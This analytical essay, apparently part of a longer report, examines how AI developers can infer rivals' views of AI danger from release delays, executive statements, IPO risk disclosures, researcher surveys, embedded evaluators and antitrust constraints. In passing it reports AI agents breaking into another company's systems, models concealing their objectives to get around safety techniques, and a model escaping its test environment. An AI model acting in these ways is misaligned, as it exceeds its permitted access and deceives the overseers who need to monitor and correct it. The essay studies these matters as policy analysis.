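In the study's simulations of the earlier move from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, giving defenders a head start was best in 80% of cases. But Anthropic sold Opus 4.6 to the public, even though Opus 4.6 had already found about 500 serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. If Anthropic had always followed the recommendations of the study's model, it would probably have held Opus 4.6 back too.

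Several changes could explain Anthropic's decision in April. The gain in hacking ability was larger, and Anthropic may have become worried only when it saw how much better Mythos Preview was at writing attacks. But the new model was also much more expensive to run, and Anthropic was closer to selling shares. The study can't show which change was responsible, because each would have led to the same justified decision.

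Amodei gave his own account in October 2026, after Nathan Calvin, a prominent critic, accused Anthropic of simply wanting to win the race to superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei defended the company by citing the four-month delay and its refusal to serve firms controlled by China. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), he said that Anthropic had opened the model to only a few partners because the safeguards against hacking had not been ready in February.

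This agrees with what Anthropic wrote in April, before anyone had asked it to prove its sincerity. The consistency counts only slightly in its favour, because a company defending itself is unlikely to change its story. If the whole four-month delay was a sacrifice, it was a large one, equal to two thirds of a six-month lead over competitors or about a fifth of an 18-month lead. But if Anthropic couldn't have served the model widely before June, it gave up much less, and Amodei could still sincerely believe that safety was the reason. He might never have had to decide whether to hold back an unsafe model when he had the spare chips to serve it.

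An outsider could settle this only by knowing what Anthropic would have done if it had plenty of chips, or if the model had been just as expensive but bad at hacking. Internal capacity plans from March might answer the first question. The closest public evidence is the restrictions on Mythos 5, which suggest that fear of hacking was enough to keep Anthropic from releasing an unguarded model once it could serve a similar one to everyone. They don't show that the same fear was decisive in April.

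A developer with a similar model may not need to know why Anthropic held back. It can judge whether unrestricted hacking abilities are dangerous from Mozilla's results, the British tests and calculations about the race between attackers and defenders, and this evidence is equally good whatever Anthropic's motive. The motive matters as a clue to what Anthropic didn't publish. If its executives acted out of fear, the unpublished test results were probably alarming, and the developer should be more cautious than the public evidence alone suggests.

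## What rivals say, disclose and tell one another

A developer that can't tell why a rival held back can consider what the rival says. In 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies spoke openly about danger, and two of them promised to let outsiders inspect their work. Such evidence can reveal a company's reasons, which restraint alone cannot. But a company can exaggerate a danger, leave one out, or talk about a different one from the one that worries the developer.

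### The call to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted AI companies to develop more capable systems more slowly so that safety research could catch up. The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that he pointed to early signs of AI improving itself and to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and, like Amodei, promised to admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the essay.

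A developer who treated these as four separate warnings would overstate the evidence, because three of the four people were responding to an essay they had just read. They also gave up little by agreeing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain chief executive is seriously worried. A worried executive might endorse such a call 90% of the time, and an unworried one 60% of the time, because it sounds responsible. The endorsement then raises the developer's estimate that the executive is worried to only 60%.

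Altman's endorsement of Amodei's call deserves more weight than Musk's. Altman had told a podcast in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so he wasn't simply following Amodei. OpenAI had also paused some of its training by then. Musk's endorsement was only three words long, and International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic was a major customer for his data centres.

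Critics suspected other motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said AI labs were stressing security because they planned to sell security products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. But Huang has an interest too, since Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if the labs slowed down.

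These criticisms show only that Amodei might have written the same essay without being worried. His reasons are more useful to a rival than his sincerity, because the rival can check them. It can measure how much its own models speed up its research and test whether its agents try to break into other companies' systems.

### What employees signed

Over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had already signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that summer. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. Leo Gao, a signatory at OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

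Some employees may have risked their careers by signing. But the letter asks for the means to slow down, which someone who puts the danger at 2% could want as much as someone who puts it at 50%. A developer also can't tell from the number of signatures how many people read the letter and declined to sign. It would learn more from who signed. Twenty signatures from the team that tests a lab's most capable models would be better evidence than 200 from its sales staff.

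The letter is evidence of what staff, rather than their employers, believe. The same is true of the anonymous warnings about unreleased models that Axios reported in November.

### Meta's delay of Muse

Mark Zuckerberg did not join the call. On 15 September he wrote that Meta had delayed Muse, its new AI agent, by several months to work on safety and security, but he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. In his view, every lab already has good reason to train its models safely, because customers won't use agents that ignore their wishes and labs are liable for harm (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

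Meta's Muse connects to people's email, health records and payment accounts. Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision* quotes Zuckerberg as saying that Meta had a "quite good" version months earlier but wanted to get the privacy and security right. He also said he had held Muse back "because we wanted it to be a better product for people". A rival that heard only about a delay "over safety" could easily have thought Meta feared a catastrophe.

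Those two motives are hard to separate, since an agent that leaks someone's medical records is both dangerous and a bad product. The delay is a useful warning to a developer building another personal agent, but very weak evidence for one deciding whether to train a more capable general model.

Zuckerberg's refusal to endorse a slowdown may be more informative than the delay. In the example above, a worried chief executive fails to endorse the call 10% of the time and an unworried one 40% of the time. A failure to endorse therefore lowers the chance that the executive is worried from 50% to 20%, a much bigger change than an endorsement produces. But a company trying to catch up, as Meta was, has a reason to oppose a slowdown even if its chief executive is worried. If a worried executive in that position would fail to endorse the call 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 43%.

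### A warning to investors

On 26 October, Anthropic published its share prospectus, the document a company must release before selling stock to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing.

The State of AI, a news site, argued in September that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss". A prospectus is different because the company's officers and directors sign it, and investors can sue if it misleads them. But such lawsuits mostly penalize companies for omitting risks, so a company with careful lawyers would probably include a warning about existential risk even if it wasn't worried.

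The length of the warnings is also a poor guide. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words and Meta's to 15,600. But the risk section from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, runs to 50,400 words, and few people expect quantum computers to cause human extinction.

Statements about what is already happening are better evidence than warnings about what could happen. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It also says the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure their alignment. Anthropic had little reason to invent such a defect in the product it was selling. A rival with similar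 models should take this less dramatic admission more seriously than the sentence about humanity.

The filing also acknowledges that people inside Anthropic share the concern about existential risk. That is close to what a rival wants to know, but it doesn't show how many people share the concern or whether they include the company's decision-makers.

Even a carefully vetted document is a poor guide to what a company will do next. In a September draft of its IPO filing, Anthropic told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was "inherent to remaining at the frontier", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. Two months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The draft may have been accurate when Anthropic wrote it, but a rival that relied on it in November would have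 expected another release.

The draft did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research. Anthropic had said separately that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July. Some safety research needs more people than chips, so a rival might be wrong to take this small share as a sign that Anthropic was less worried than it claimed.

### Why a worried lab may go ahead

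Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. KBC reported that Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, called it "kind of crazy" that companies were still pushing forward after that summer's incidents.

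Releasing one model doesn't contradict these estimates, because they cover all future AI and Anthropic may have thought that this version of Opus added almost nothing to the danger. But Anthropic was also training more powerful systems, the kind Amodei and Hubinger fear. So a lab's decision to go ahead or hold back does not necessarily show how dangerous it thinks AI is.

This removes some of the reassurance a developer can draw from a rival's release. In the earlier example, one rival's American release raised the chance of a good step from 54% to 91%, assuming the rival had followed its own tests. If there was an even chance that the rival would have released whatever the tests showed, that figure rises only to 75%.

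A lab might also go ahead because it expects a less careful rival to go ahead anyway, as in the benevolent preemption described earlier. Amodei wrote that not building the technology "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", though he also called building it too fast "reckless".

Suppose a lab thinks its own system would have a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a less careful rival's system a 25% chance. Only the first system built can cause the catastrophe. If the lab stays out, the rival has a 90% chance of building its system anyway, so the risk is 22.5%. If the lab builds too, it has an even chance of finishing before a rival that builds and is certain to be first if the rival doesn't, so the risk is 19.5%. A lab that cares only about avoiding catastrophe will therefore go ahead, even though it sees nearly a one in five chance of a catastrophe from its own system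 or the rival's.

Now suppose the rival has only a 50% chance of building the system. The risk is 12.5% if the same lab stays out and 17.5% if it takes part, so it should hold back. It should take part once the rival's chance of building the system passes 75%. The lab would then move from restraint to release without changing its estimate of how dangerous the two systems are, and an onlooker would be wrong to conclude that it had become less afraid.

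Two labs can each believe that the other is the careless one. Both then go ahead, and each takes the other's decision as proof that its own was necessary.

### What AI researchers believe

A developer needs some idea of what people in the field think before it looks at any particular rival. Grace and colleagues ran one of the largest surveys of AI researchers in 2023 and published it in a journal in 2025. In it, 1,321 people gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), which reanalyses the data, reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

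The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. The spread of answers is a better starting assumption about rivals than the mean or the median, because a developer that assumed every rival believed 5% would overlook the possibility that one believed 50%.

A rival's restraint is weak evidence of where in that spread its view lies. A crude version of the survey, with about the same mean and standard deviation as the real answers, has half of the researchers putting the danger at 1%, another 35% at 15%, and the remaining 15% at 70%. Suppose a rival is equally likely to hold any researcher's view, and that it would hold back from a release 50% of the time if it put the danger at 1%, 60% if it put it at 15%, and 90% if it put it at 70%. If it holds back, the expected value of its estimate rises from 16% to 22%, but there is still a 42% chance that it puts the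 danger at 1%.

The survey is a limited guide to rival labs because its respondents were researchers in general, not the executives who decide on releases, and they answered before the incidents of 2026. The question also covers all future AI, so a developer can't use the answers as estimates of the danger of releasing one model.

Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose answers clustered around 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk warns that the models were probably reproducing published surveys and other training data. A developer that asked its own model for a second opinion might therefore get the same researchers' answers back.

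### Reports, shared tests and outside evaluators

A company can also disclose its findings directly. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed that the company was keeping Model 2 internal but gave little explanation. The system card for Mythos Preview was more useful to rivals because it gave a reason. Anthropic chose what to include in both documents.

Labs can reduce this problem by testing one another's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025 and published the results. Because they tested models that had already been released, the exercise could reveal dangers that a model's developer had missed, but not why either company had held a model back. A lab could learn that only if a competitor showed it a model that the competitor had decided not to release.

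Amodei's proposal avoids giving a competitor such access by embedding outside evaluators in Anthropic's offices. They would have desks, badges, company laptops and "permissions mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have", and would check the company's safety practices and report incidents. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives METR as an example of a suitable organisation.

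An evaluator with this access could see whether a model failed a safety test, whether the lab had enough chips to sell it, and what executives said when they decided. It could therefore tell apart most of the explanations for restraint that look alike from outside. But rivals benefit only if the evaluator is allowed to publish what it learns. If it can publish only incidents, a model that the lab quietly shelves after a bad test might never appear in its reports. An evaluator that depends on a lab for access may also be reluctant to embarrass it.

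Using the same evaluator everywhere would make the labs' results easier to compare, but the labs would then share its mistakes.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, lets member companies exchange safety information privately. It is better suited to technical warnings, such as a new way around a model's safeguards, than to explanations of business decisions. A member could learn about a danger through it without learning whether the company that found the danger had delayed anything.

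*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities and pause if a model fails. In one version, a single auditor tests several companies' models, and all the companies pause if any model fails. Everyone would then know that the companies had paused and why. But the other companies' pauses would not be further evidence of danger, because those companies would have paused in response to someone else's result.

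| Channel | Would rivals learn that a lab held back? | Would they learn why? |
|---|---|---|
| Published risk report | Often | Only if the lab chooses to explain |
| Shared tests of models on sale | No | No, though they may learn of a danger |
| Embedded evaluators | Only if the evaluators may publish it | Only if the evaluators may publish it |
| Frontier Model Forum | Rarely | They may learn of a danger, but not whether it stopped a release |
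| Pausing under a shared auditor | Yes | Yes, a failed test |

### What competition law allows rivals to discuss

Asking a rival why it held back would be the simplest way to find out, but competition law may discourage the rival from answering. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as agreements to produce less. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that an agreement among AI labs to slow down could look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation. A lab that pauses on its own makes no such agreement, but it may still worry about explaining its plans privately to a competitor.

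*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the labs that working together could attract regulators. It also quotes a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could keep this promise only if it knew how close its rivals were and how careful they were.

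Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an exemption from competition law. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and didn't need a waiver to talk about it, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. Developers outside those three companies had no way to know what they discussed.

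A 2014 statement by the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department treats the exchange of technical information about cyber threats as unlikely to cause antitrust problems, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The statement distinguishes this from sharing prices, output or strategic plans, and it does not settle whether labs may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

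If the same distinction applies to AI, a lab can more safely tell a rival "our model learned to escape its test environment" than "we will delay our model until March". The finding is usually more useful than the date to a developer trying to learn about danger, because it can show whether the rival's doubts were mild or severe, which a refusal to release doesn't show. But a lab could report a real flaw while delaying its product for lack of chips, so the finding doesn't establish what stopped the release.

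Lawyers disagree about how far labs can cooperate. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the labs made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down. He thinks they should have developed safety procedures together and let slower releases follow from them. David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe promotes competition and that existing doctrine protects it. The question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether labs that coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons need special protection.

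Regulators also have good reason to be wary of cooperation between rivals. The European Commission fined a group of carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhaust systems and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI labs that compared their safeguards could similarly settle on the least that all of them would accept. A developer that saw the same safeguards at four labs might then wrongly conclude that each lab had independently judged them good enough.

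Even a lawful agreement to pause would make restraint less informative. Each lab would hold back because the others had agreed to, so the agreement would act like the shared cause in the earlier calculation. To preserve some of the information, each lab could give an outside evaluator its own estimate of the danger before negotiations began. The evaluator could publish the estimates together, without release dates, so that each lab would learn how its judgment compared with the others'.
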